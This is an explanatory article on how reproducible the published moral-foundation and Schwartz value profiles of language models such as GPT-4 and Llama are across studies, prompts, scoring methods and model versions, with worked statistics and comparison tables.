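# Reproducibility of published language model value profiles across studies and model versions

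## What a value profile is and what it means to reproduce one

A value profile is a set of scores, one per value or moral foundation, that researchers report for a language model such as GPT-4. To obtain the scores, they give the model a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and average its answers. Several research groups have published profiles for what they call the same model, and their results only partly agree. How closely the profiles should agree depends on what the later study repeated from the earlier one and on which feature of the scores a reader compares.

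Most published profiles cover models released before 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the earlier versions of Meta's Llama. They record how those models answered and do not describe the models in use at the end of 2026.

### Two theories and four questionnaires

Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into kinds called foundations. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes the original five: care for the vulnerable, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, a concern with contamination that many papers call sanctity. Later work added liberty, a resentment of domination. Psychologists call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. In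 the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher on the individualizing foundations and conservatives higher on the binding ones, so some authors infer a model's political leaning from its profile.

The standard instrument is Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ-30. Half of its 30 scored items name a consideration, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally", and the respondent rates its relevance to judgments of right and wrong from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The other half are statements that the respondent rates from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two extra, unscored questions help detect careless respondents, including one about the moral relevance of being good at maths.

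Respondents to the MFQ-2, a 36-item revision of the MFQ-30, rate items such as "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue" from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality, which concerns equal shares, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match contributions. A person can care about both or neither. A fairness score from the MFQ-30 therefore has no single counterpart in an MFQ-2 profile.

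The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) replace abstract principles with short scenes that each violate one foundation. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested 21 models on 116 of them. One fairness vignette reads "You see a student copying a classmate's answer sheet on a makeup final exam", and answers range from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The set also covers liberty and, for comparison, includes breaches of mere custom, such as refusing to give up a rotary phone. A respondent may rate loyalty as highly relevant in the abstract but judge a disloyal act mildly, so MFQ and MFV profiles can differ without either being wrong.

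Schwartz values come from a separate theory, summarised in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021). The theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible motives side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others, are opposite power and achievement, while self-direction and stimulation are opposite conformity, tradition and security. A later refinement divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person in a sentence or two, for example "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, usually from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and only the longest yields scores for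 all nineteen values.

### From one question to a published score

A template is the text that turns a questionnaire item into a prompt. For one of Kirgis's care vignettes, "a girl laughing at another student forgetting her lines at a school play", the template adds an instruction to rate how wrong the behaviour is, five labelled options in ascending order, and an instruction to answer with the number alone. Another paper's template might list the options from worst to mildest, use letters instead of numbers, or invite an explanation before the answer. Papers can also differ in how many items they send together. Kirgis made a separate request for each vignette so that no answer could influence the next, whereas Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, placed all 57 PVQ items in a single prompt.

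The researchers then send the request to a named model. A snapshot is a dated, nominally fixed version, such as gpt-4-0613. An alias is a name like "GPT-4", which the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Providers can also make a silent update, which is an unannounced change to the system behind an unchanged name. Results reported for "GPT-4" in two papers may therefore come from different systems, and nobody can tell afterwards unless each paper gives a snapshot and the dates of its runs.

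A language model answers by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and choosing one. Temperature controls how random that choice is. At 0 the software takes the most likely candidate, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, that always taking the most likely answer makes a result easier to repeat but may hide the range of answers the model would otherwise give. Kirgis left temperature at each provider's default. Rozen and colleagues ran everything once at 0 and once at 0.7.

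Then someone has to turn one or more replies into a number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the school-play vignette a 70 percent chance of "3", 20 percent of "2" and 8 percent of "4". A run at temperature 0 returns 3. Ten runs at a higher temperature might return seven 3s, two 2s and a 4, for a mean of 2.9. Kirgis averaged ten queries in this way for most models. For xAI's models and for OpenAI's models without built-in reasoning, the provider reveals the probabilities, and there Kirgis multiplied each of the three likeliest answers by its probability and added the products:

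3 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.08 = 2.82

The printed formula does not divide by the combined probability of the three answers, which is 0.98 here. Dividing by it would give 2.88. These gaps are trivial, but they widen when the probability is split more evenly between answers. If a model has a 51 percent chance of answering "1" and a 49 percent chance of answering "4", temperature 0 gives a score of 1, while the average over many runs is about 2.5.

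Software then parses each reply to extract the number. Some replies contain no usable number because the model refuses or doesn't follow the requested format, and researchers then ask again, drop the item or fill in a value. Rozen and colleagues excluded one combination of model, prompt and temperature because they could not parse its output.

The last step is to combine the items for each foundation or value, and conventions for this also vary. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's self-scoring form adds up six answers per foundation, which gives totals from 0 to 30, while the MFQ-2 takes means. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study of human respondents, codes the MFV from 1 to 5, which makes every score one point higher than it would be under a 0-to-4 coding. The direction of a scale can also differ. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey instruments,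 lists the 21-item PVQ with 1 for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all", so a low number means the value is important. In Schwartz's comparison of the instruments, the PVQ scale runs from 0 to 6. A reader who compares two published tables without checking the coding can mistake a difference in scoring for a conflict between results.

### Centring

Many Schwartz studies make one more adjustment before they publish. Centring means subtracting a respondent's mean rating from each of that respondent's scores. Take an invented model with these PVQ scores:

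| | Benevolence | Universalism | Self-direction | Security | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Centred | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0 |

If a different template lowered every raw score by one point, the centred row would not change. But if only power changed, from 2.5 to 5.0, the mean would rise to 5.1 and centred benevolence would drop from +0.9 to +0.4, even though the model's answers about benevolence had not changed. A centred score measures one value relative to the others in the same questionnaire, so it is not comparable with a raw score from another paper.

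Researchers usually centre ratings because people use rating scales differently, with some agreeing with nearly everything, and because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a person's mean rating can itself be meaningful, since someone who rates all values highly may be more guided by values. They also discuss a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which the correlation between power and the personality trait of agreeableness is −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with raw ones. Whether a model's mean rating reflects anything beyond its habits with number scales is an open question, but readers don't have to settle it if a paper reports both centred and raw results.

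Rozen and colleagues subtracted the mean of all items, which equals the mean of the value scores because their questionnaire has three items for every value. The 21-item version has three items for universalism and two for most other values, so the two means can differ.

### What a second study repeats

In the narrowest sense, reproducing a profile means rerunning the same procedure on the same snapshot and getting similar scores. This measures test–retest reliability, which is how closely the scores agree when nothing has been deliberately changed. Sampling at a temperature above 0 is the obvious source of differences. A failure here undermines any broader comparison, because scores from two papers cannot be expected to agree more closely than scores from repeated runs of one paper's procedure.

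A new study of the same model snapshot may use a different prompt template, temperature or questionnaire. If its results match the published profile, the profile holds under both methods. If they differ, it remains unclear which method, if either, describes the model better.

Studying a later version of a model is different from repeating a study on the same version, because developers retrain their models. If the later version scores lower on loyalty, both profiles may be correct. The difference counts as a finding about the models if the procedure stayed the same.

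Two papers rarely differ in only one of these respects. A group that profiles "GPT-4" a year after another group has probably written its own template, chosen its own temperature and reached a different snapshot through the same alias. If the two groups' loyalty scores differ by half a point, readers cannot tell why from the published numbers alone. To separate the causes, researchers need experiments that change one thing at a time, or a statistical analysis that divides the total variation into the parts due to each source, called variance components.

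Ye and colleagues explain that reliability statistics for human tests assume the person has fairly stable traits, so inconsistent results mostly point to a problem with the questionnaire. With a language model, the questionnaire may be unsuitable and the model itself may also be unstable.

### Level, shape and model ranking

Two profiles can agree in one respect and clash in another. Level refers to the absolute scores. The natural measure is the mean absolute difference: take the gap between the two studies on each foundation, ignore its sign, and average. Shape is the order of the values within one profile. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures it across foundations. With n foundations, no ties, and d for the difference between a foundation's ranks in the two studies,

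ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

In this invented example, two studies give the same model the MFQ-30 and report means on the 0-to-5 scale. The bottom row uses real data, the averages Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported for politically moderate Americans, divided by six to turn totals into means.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
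|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A (invented) | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Study B (invented) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 |

Both studies rank the foundations in the same order, so ρ is 1, but the mean absolute difference between their scores is 0.9, almost a fifth of the scale. Centring both profiles reduces the difference to 0.04, so nearly all of the disagreement is a uniform shift. Because of this shift, Study A places the model above moderate Americans on loyalty, authority and purity, while Study B places it below them. Study B could therefore describe the model as liberal-leaning and Study A could not, despite the perfect rank correlation.

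With only five foundations, ρ is also a coarse measure. If two neighbouring foundations swap ranks, it falls to 0.9, even if their scores differed by only a tenth of a point. Five of the 120 possible orders give a ρ of 0.9 or more against any given profile, so a random order would reach 0.9 about once in 24 tries. The test is much stricter with the nineteen Schwartz values.

Model ranking is the order of several models on a single value, for instance which of four models scores highest on loyalty. Kendall's W measures how well several studies agree on such an order. Each study ranks the models, and one adds up the ranks each model received. If m studies rank n models without ties, and S is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average, then

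W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Kendall's W is 1 when all studies produce the same order and 0 when the rank totals are equal. Suppose that two studies rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and a third study swaps the top two. The rank totals are 4, 5, 9 and 12, the sum of their squared deviations from the mean (S) is 41, and W is 0.91. With only two studies, W equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, so a W of 0.5 can look like moderate agreement even though the two rankings are uncorrelated.

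Model ranking can be reproduced even when score levels are not, because a template that lowers every model's scores equally doesn't change their order. Ranking can also change while the shape of each profile stays the same. For example, every model may score highest on care and lowest on purity in both studies, while models that differ by only a few hundredths on loyalty switch order on that value.

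### Reproducible and valid are different things

A score can recur exactly without measuring a value. A model that answers "3" to every item produces the same flat profile each time, with a mean absolute difference of zero between runs. A model that always picks the first option also reproduces its profile exactly, as long as the order of the options stays the same. Ye and colleagues distinguish reliability, the consistency of results, from validity, whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They list several ways validity can fail for language models. Because the questionnaires are public, a model may have been trained on the items and may repeat memorized material. A human concept such as loyalty may also not apply to a system that has no group to be loyal to.

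Rozen and colleagues, for example, checked validity by testing whether neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle rise and fall together in a model's answers, as they do in people's. The result depended heavily on the prompt. A model can fail this test even if its mean profile ranks the values in the same order as people do.

Reproducibility is a weaker requirement than validity, but a profile has to be reproducible before it makes sense to ask whether it is valid. If a model's loyalty score drops by a point when the order of the answer options changes, the original score at least partly reflected the prompt template.

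## Moral-foundation profiles reported for the same models

Seven papers published between 2023 and 2026 report moral-foundation profiles for OpenAI's GPT models, and four of them also cover Meta's Llama models. Care scores higher than loyalty in nearly all the profiles, but the size of the gap varies, so the models look politically liberal in some and conservative in others.

### What each paper measured

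The oldest profiles are of GPT-3. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) used the MFQ-30 to test four of the GPT-3 versions that OpenAI called engines: Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3. Two later papers tested the same GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0613. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used the MFQ-30 and 68 of the vignettes, while *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked the model to agree or disagree with items from both instruments. For *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues typed 90 vignettes into the public chat version of GPT-4.

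GPT-4o mini also has two profiles. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) used the MFQ-2, and *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) used the MFQ-30. Kirgis's 116-vignette study includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and three Llama models.

| Study | Models, as named | Instrument | Template | Temperature | Runs | Scoring |
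|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | GPT-3 Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2, DaVinci3 | MFQ-30 | One item at a time, verbal labels, one labelled example | 0 | 50 per item (main text) or 6 (appendix) | Majority answer or average, 0–5 |
| Nunes and colleagues | gpt-4-0613 | MFQ-30 and 68 vignettes | Both instruments in one conversation, shuffled items, numbers only | 1.2 | 200 | Averages, 0–5 and 1–5 |
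| Ji and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, gpt-4-0613, LLaMA-2 70B | Adapted MFQ-30 and vignettes | Agree or disagree; separately, choose between two statements | 0.7 | 5 | Points based on human averages |
| Aksoy | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MFQ-2 | Verbal labels, no explanation, list of banned words | Not reported | 100 per language | Average, 1–5 |
| Kirgis | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Llama 4 Scout | 116 vignettes | One per request, number first, optional comment | Provider default | 10, or one reply weighted by probability | Average, 0–4 |
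| Oliver and colleagues | "GPT-4" in the chat interface; identifier in a supplement | 90 vignettes | Introduction about a study of ethics, then a rating and a one-sentence reason | 0 | 5 | Average, 0–4 |
| Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three GPT-4.1 models, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | MFQ-30 | One item per request, number first, then reasoning | 0.1 | 10 per item | Average, 0–5 |

Features of some of these templates could plausibly move the scores. Abdulhai and colleagues showed the models an irrelevant worked example, "The sky is blue. Label: very relevant", and varied the label so that no single one would bias the answers. Their main text describes taking the most common of 50 answers to each item, but their appendix also describes averaging six answers, one for each possible label. The two rules can give quite different scores when the answers are split. Aksoy told the models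 never to use words such as "cannot" and "however" and to avoid negative sentences about the subject. These instructions discourage refusals and may also discourage low ratings.

The next table gives the scores by model line. For the MFQ-2, the fairness column shows equality first and proportionality second.

| Line | Model and study | Scale | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
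| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | DaVinci2, Abdulhai and colleagues | MFQ-30, 0–5 | Plotted only | Plotted only | Plotted only | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, Ji and colleagues | Points | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aksoy | MFQ-2, 1–5 | 4.92 | 2.99 / 4.42 | 4.06 | 3.68 | 3.18 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613, Nunes and colleagues | MFQ-30, 0–5 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
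| | gpt-4-0613, Ji and colleagues | Points | 12.1 | 13.3 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| | GPT-4, Oliver and colleagues | Vignettes, 0–4 | 2.52 | 2.98 | 1.30 | In supplement | In supplement |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues | MFQ-30, 0–5 | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 1.83 |
| | GPT-4o mini, Costa and colleagues | MFQ-30, 0–5 | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| | GPT-4o-mini, Aksoy | MFQ-2, 1–5 | 4.90 | 2.79 / 4.18 | 3.92 | 3.80 | 3.35 |
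| Llama | LLaMA-2 70B, Ji and colleagues | Points | 13.2 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, Aksoy | MFQ-2, 1–5 | 4.12 | 2.67 / 3.98 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 2.67 |
| | Llama 4 Scout, Costa and colleagues | MFQ-30, 0–5 | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick, Costa and colleagues | MFQ-30, 0–5 | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 |

Kirgis presents the vignette study's results as plots, so the study has no row in the table. No two papers in the table give average scores for the same model on the same instrument and scale, so the published numbers do not establish whether the level of any model's profile has been reproduced. Comparisons can use only the shape of the profiles and the ranking of models.

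Costa and colleagues also attach a standard error to each score and say in the caption that it comes from repeated runs. That can't be right, because they give Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a care score of 4.35 ± 0.65, and ten runs averaging 4.35 on a 0-to-5 scale could produce a standard error of at most 0.56. Six items, five averaging 5.0 and one averaging 1.1, would give exactly 4.35 ± 0.65. The errors therefore seem to show how much the items within a foundation differ, so readers can't use them to judge how closely a second run would match.

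### Care above loyalty, almost everywhere

The ranking of care above loyalty is reproducible across three instruments and most of the models. Costa and colleagues found it in 14 of the 15 models they tested. The exception is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 2.00 on both. Fairness ranks above loyalty in all 15. Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 in eight languages, and care ranks above loyalty in all 24 combinations of model and language for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. GPT-4's vignette ratings from Oliver and colleagues have the same order, as does DaVinci2's profile from 2023, where care and fairness come first.

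Fairness is harder to compare because the MFQ-2 splits it into equality and proportionality. Equality ranks below loyalty in all 24 of Aksoy's combinations, while proportionality ranks above loyalty in 22 of them. The wording of the items helps explain the difference. Most equality items propose equal incomes or resources, such as the claim that the world would be better "if everyone made the same amount of money", whereas the MFQ-30's fairness items mostly concern rights, justice and fair treatment. A model can endorse justice in general and still reject equal pay for everyone. Averaging equality and proportionality into a single fairness score would put fairness below loyalty for all three models in English.

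Purity's rank also depends on the instrument. It is the lowest score for GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models on the MFQ-30, but loyalty is lowest on the vignettes. In the data from Oliver and colleagues, GPT-4's average for care and fairness exceeds its average for loyalty, authority and purity by 0.74. If that contrast weights the foundations equally, authority and purity together average about 2.4, only slightly below care at 2.52. The purity vignettes include a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner, while the MFQ-30 asks about chastity and acting in ways God would approve of. A model could condemn the act in the vignette while giving little weight to chastity or God's approval.

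Even the ranking of foundations that does recur is weak evidence of a model's politics, because people tend to share it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranks the five foundations in the same order as the moderate Americans in Graham, Haidt and Nosek's scoring form (Spearman's ρ = 1), but its scores differ from theirs by an average of 1.1 points, more than a fifth of the scale. It scores higher on care and fairness and more than a point lower on each of the other three.

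### Two profiles of GPT-4o mini

The results for GPT-4o mini come closest to a direct comparison, and they conflict. Costa and colleagues found purity highest among the three binding foundations, followed by authority and then loyalty. Aksoy found the reverse order, with loyalty highest and purity lowest. Across the four foundations that the two instruments share, Spearman's ρ is 0.2. Adding fairness raises it to 0.6 if fairness is matched with proportionality, and lowers it to 0 if fairness is matched with equality.

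By contrast, Aksoy's English profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini have the foundations in the same order and differ by only 0.15 points on average. Aksoy's profiles of two models are therefore more alike than two profiles of the same model by different authors.

Different items could explain this. The MFQ-30 asks whether people should stand by relatives "even when they have done something wrong", a demanding form of loyalty. Several MFQ-2 items are milder, such as one about loyalty among members of a sports team. The prompt templates also differ, and a change of prompt can matter a lot. In Aksoy's data, GPT-3.5-Turbo's loyalty score is 4.06 when the questions and instructions are in English and 2.46 when they are in Spanish. Neither paper gives a dated snapshot for GPT-4o mini, so the model may also have changed.

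Combining the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as if they were versions of one model would be a mistake. Under the same template, Costa and colleagues' scores for the two differ by an average of 0.81 points, and by 1.49 points on purity.

### Scores that measure agreement with people

Ji and colleagues have the model answer "agree" or "disagree" to statements that people have rated. If the model agrees with a statement, it receives H points, where H is the average human rating. Otherwise it receives M − H, where M is the top of the scale. These points therefore have a different meaning from questionnaire totals, although they look similar.

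Take two purity items for which the paper supplies human averages. People gave 3.23 to the statement that one should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed, and 2.15 to the statement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. With M at 5, the possible totals are:

| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Agree with both | 3.23 + 2.15 = 5.38 |
| Disagree with both | 1.77 + 2.85 = 4.62 |
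| Agree with the first, disagree with the second | 3.23 + 2.85 = 6.08 |

The model earns the highest purity score by rejecting one of the purity statements. So the score measures how well its answers match the side of the scale that people favoured, not how strongly it endorses purity. The human averages also set the maximum for each foundation, so part of the profile's shape comes from the people in the earlier surveys. The counts of care against loyalty above therefore exclude these scores.

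Ranking the models on a single total is more defensible, but the format matters here too. In a second test, Ji and colleagues had the model pick the more moral of two statements and gave it a point for choosing the one with the higher human average.

| Model | Agree or disagree, MFQ-30 total | Choice between two, MFQ-30 total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 58.5 | 8.0 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 56.6 | 9.8 |
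| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 54.7 | 12.4 |

The order of these three models reverses between the two tasks, although the researchers, models, temperature and source questionnaire are the same. Across all five models in the study, including Zephyr and Google's Gemma, ρ between the two rankings is −0.2. LLaMA-2 had the best purity score of the five when it could agree or disagree, but scored zero on purity when it had to choose. The researchers suspect that models recognise keywords without grasping the principles behind them.

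### Conservative GPT-3, liberal successors

The published results conflict most on politics. Abdulhai and colleagues compared each model's profile with those of liberal, moderate and conservative people in three samples: anonymous internet volunteers, American students and Korean students. They measured the distance between a model and a group by adding up the absolute differences on the five moral foundations. Among the internet volunteers, DaVinci2's distance was 1.23 from conservatives, 1.48 from moderates and 4.03 from liberals. Across four models and three samples, the nearest group was conservative in nine of the twelve comparisons and moderate in the other three.

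Averaged across the five foundations, DaVinci2 differed from conservatives by 0.25 points, from moderates by 0.30 and from liberals by 0.81. It was clearly further from liberals than from the other two groups, which were almost equally close. DaVinci3 was closest to moderate Koreans, at a total distance of 1.817, compared with 1.833 for liberal Koreans.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the training data leaned slightly conservative and that later training on human feedback, which they believed DaVinci3 had received, corrected this lean. They also suggested that the training text may have contained completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives. Nunes and colleagues cited a similar right-leaning result from Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), but in that study the model's declared political side depended on the order of the answer options.

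The model's similarity to conservatives also has a simpler explanation. Conservatives rate the five foundations more evenly than liberals do, so a model that hardly distinguishes between the items will usually score closer to conservatives. DaVinci2 rated the foundations fairly evenly, though it rated care and fairness highest. This pattern also explains how later authors can accurately cite the same paper for findings that sound opposite. Nunes and colleagues cite it for GPT-3's conservative tendency, and Oliver and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models score high on care and fairness.

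The later profiles mostly lean the other way. Kirgis compared models with a nationally representative American sample. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. The MFQ-30 scores from Costa and colleagues can be similarly compared with those of the moderate Americans in the scoring form. In the table below, a larger gap looks more liberal. The gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.

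| | Average of care and fairness | Average of loyalty, authority and purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Americans | 3.39 | 2.51 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.90 | 3.43 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.40 | 1.33 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.87 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.48 | 2.86 | 1.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.20 | 2.45 | 1.74 |

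GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its series, has a flatter profile than moderate Americans. By the reasoning used to label DaVinci2 conservative, it would look conservative too. The full-size GPT-4.1 has a gap more than three times as large as the moderates'. The same team tested both models with the same prompts and settings, so the contrast between early and late GPT models also exists between small and large ones of the same generation.

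Kirgis found a similar trend on the vignettes. As each provider's models became larger and more capable, they moved further from the human average, mainly by giving less weight to loyalty and authority. Costa and colleagues' data support this for OpenAI and Meta but not for Google or xAI, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 4 Fast have wider gaps than the larger models from the same provider.

Some of the change from early to late models is probably real. Kirgis used one template throughout, and GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell outside the cluster that the later OpenAI models formed. But that study covers only models released after GPT-3. The GPT-3 profiles and the later ones differ in training method, model size, prompt, scoring method, and the people used for comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for the nearest political group, while Kirgis measured differences from a national average. None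 of the seven papers tests GPT-4o with Abdulhai and colleagues' prompt or DaVinci2 with a later one, so the published profiles can't show how much of the shift from conservative-looking to liberal-looking comes from the models themselves.

### Abstract ratings and concrete judgments

Nunes and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's answers to the MFQ-30 questionnaire predict its wrongness ratings of vignettes. In each of 200 conversations, gpt-4-0613 completed the questionnaire and rated 68 vignettes, with the questionnaire first in half of the conversations and the vignettes first in the rest. After removing invalid replies, the researchers treated each conversation as if it were one person and used the five MFQ scores to predict the average wrongness rating for each type of vignette. They measured how well the scores predicted the ratings with R², the share of the variation in the ratings that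 the five scores together account for. They did the same for Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

| Vignettes about | GPT-4, R² | Claude 2.1, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional care | 0.031 | 0.072 |
| Physical care | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Fairness | 0.028 | 0.053 |
| Loyalty | 0.047 | 0.102 |
| Authority | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| Purity | 0.036 | 0.074 |
| Liberty | 0.059 | 0.100 |

In the 2015 human study by Clifford and colleagues that introduced the vignettes, R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.38. People's scores on a foundation also consistently predicted their judgments of the matching vignettes, so people who said loyalty matters, for example, tended to condemn disloyal acts.

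GPT-4's figures are close to what chance would produce. Five unrelated predictors and about 180 conversations would give an R² of roughly 0.03 on average, and GPT-4's seven values average 0.036. Of the 35 relationships in the GPT-4 analysis, two are significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. One of the two is an expected relationship, in which a higher loyalty score went with harsher ratings of disloyalty. Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models are "moral hypocrites", meaning that the models endorse values in the abstract but fail to apply them to cases.

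That conclusion depends on treating each conversation as if it were a different person. People hold different values, so a study of people has real differences to correlate. Conversations with one model differ mainly through random sampling and the order of the material. A low R² is therefore compatible with complete coherence, because a model that expressed perfectly coherent values identically every time would have no variation in its scores to correlate.

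This reply is strong for Claude 2.1. When the questionnaire came first, Claude gave the same answer to each of the 30 items in every valid conversation, so the MFQ scores did not vary in more than half of its data.

This explanation works less well for GPT-4, which ran at a high temperature and gave the same answer every time to at most five scored MFQ items, depending on the order. Cronbach's α, a measure of how closely items on the same foundation move together, averaged 0.81 for the questionnaire and 0.72 for the vignettes. This suggests that some conversations produced higher scores across a whole foundation, so the variation was not just noise in individual answers and could have correlated between the two instruments. It is unclear why those conversations differed. GPT-4 answered long lists of items in one reply, and a high rating early in the list may have raised later ones. That would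 increase α within each instrument but would not necessarily carry over to the other.

A closer parallel to the human study would compare different models, asking whether those that rate loyalty highly in the abstract also judge disloyal acts harshly. A rough comparison is possible for the five models that appear in both Kirgis and Costa and colleagues. Their MFQ-30 loyalty scores are 1.42 for GPT-4.1, 2.26 for GPT-4o, 2.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.95 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.37 for Llama 4 Scout. The two OpenAI models score lowest, and in Kirgis's vignettes OpenAI's models on average judged disloyalty more leniently than any other provider's. If the order were random, two given models would take the bottom two of five places one time in ten. This is slight evidence, but it suggests that abstract and concrete loyalty may be correlated across models, even though they are not across repeated conversations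 with GPT-4.

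## Schwartz value profiles reported for the same models

When researchers give language models a version of the PVQ, universalism, benevolence and self-direction usually rank near the top and power ranks last. The order of the values in between varies from paper to paper. The pattern weakens when models respond to realistic situations instead of questionnaire items, and in one such study GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama model do not show it at all.

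### The studies

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 with the 57-item PVQ in August 2023, ten times each at default settings. The prompt told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality, and asked how well each item matched the personality they wanted. *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024), a study of medical dilemmas that shares three authors with the first paper, repeated the questionnaire 20 times on each of the four models that November.

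Rozen and colleagues gave the same 57 items to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, among other models, but asked the standard question of how much each person described "is like you". They collected 300 completed questionnaires for each prompt and temperature. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

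In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) replaced the questionnaire with replies to realistic questions. They took 104 questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. They asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their "own thoughts". To find out which values a reply measures, they had people rate the same replies and fill in the 21-item PVQ. A reply counts towards power, for example, if people's ratings of it correlate at 0.3 or more with their power scores.

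All of these papers except Segerer's give centred scores. Centring doesn't change the order of the values, so readers can compare orders even where they can't compare levels. Segerer plots raw averages for four broad groups of values instead of the ten separate ones, so that study has no row in the table below.

The table lists values from highest to lowest, with an equals sign for ties. The rows from Rozen and colleagues average the nineteen narrower values into the usual ten, leaving out humility and face (concern for one's public image), which have no clear place among the ten. In the "goal" rows, the model answered as a person who cares about a stated goal, and in the "name" rows, as a person with a given title and surname. All model rows use temperature 0, and those from Han and colleagues are averages over six prompts.

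| Model | Study | Order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Han and colleagues | Security, self-direction, benevolence = stimulation, power = achievement, tradition, universalism, conformity, hedonism |
| GPT-4 | Rozen and colleagues, goal | Universalism, benevolence, self-direction, security, achievement, hedonism = conformity, stimulation, tradition, power |
| GPT-4 | Rozen and colleagues, name | Benevolence = self-direction, universalism, security, hedonism, achievement, stimulation, conformity, tradition, power |
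| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Han and colleagues | Benevolence, self-direction, universalism, security, conformity, stimulation, hedonism, power, tradition, achievement |
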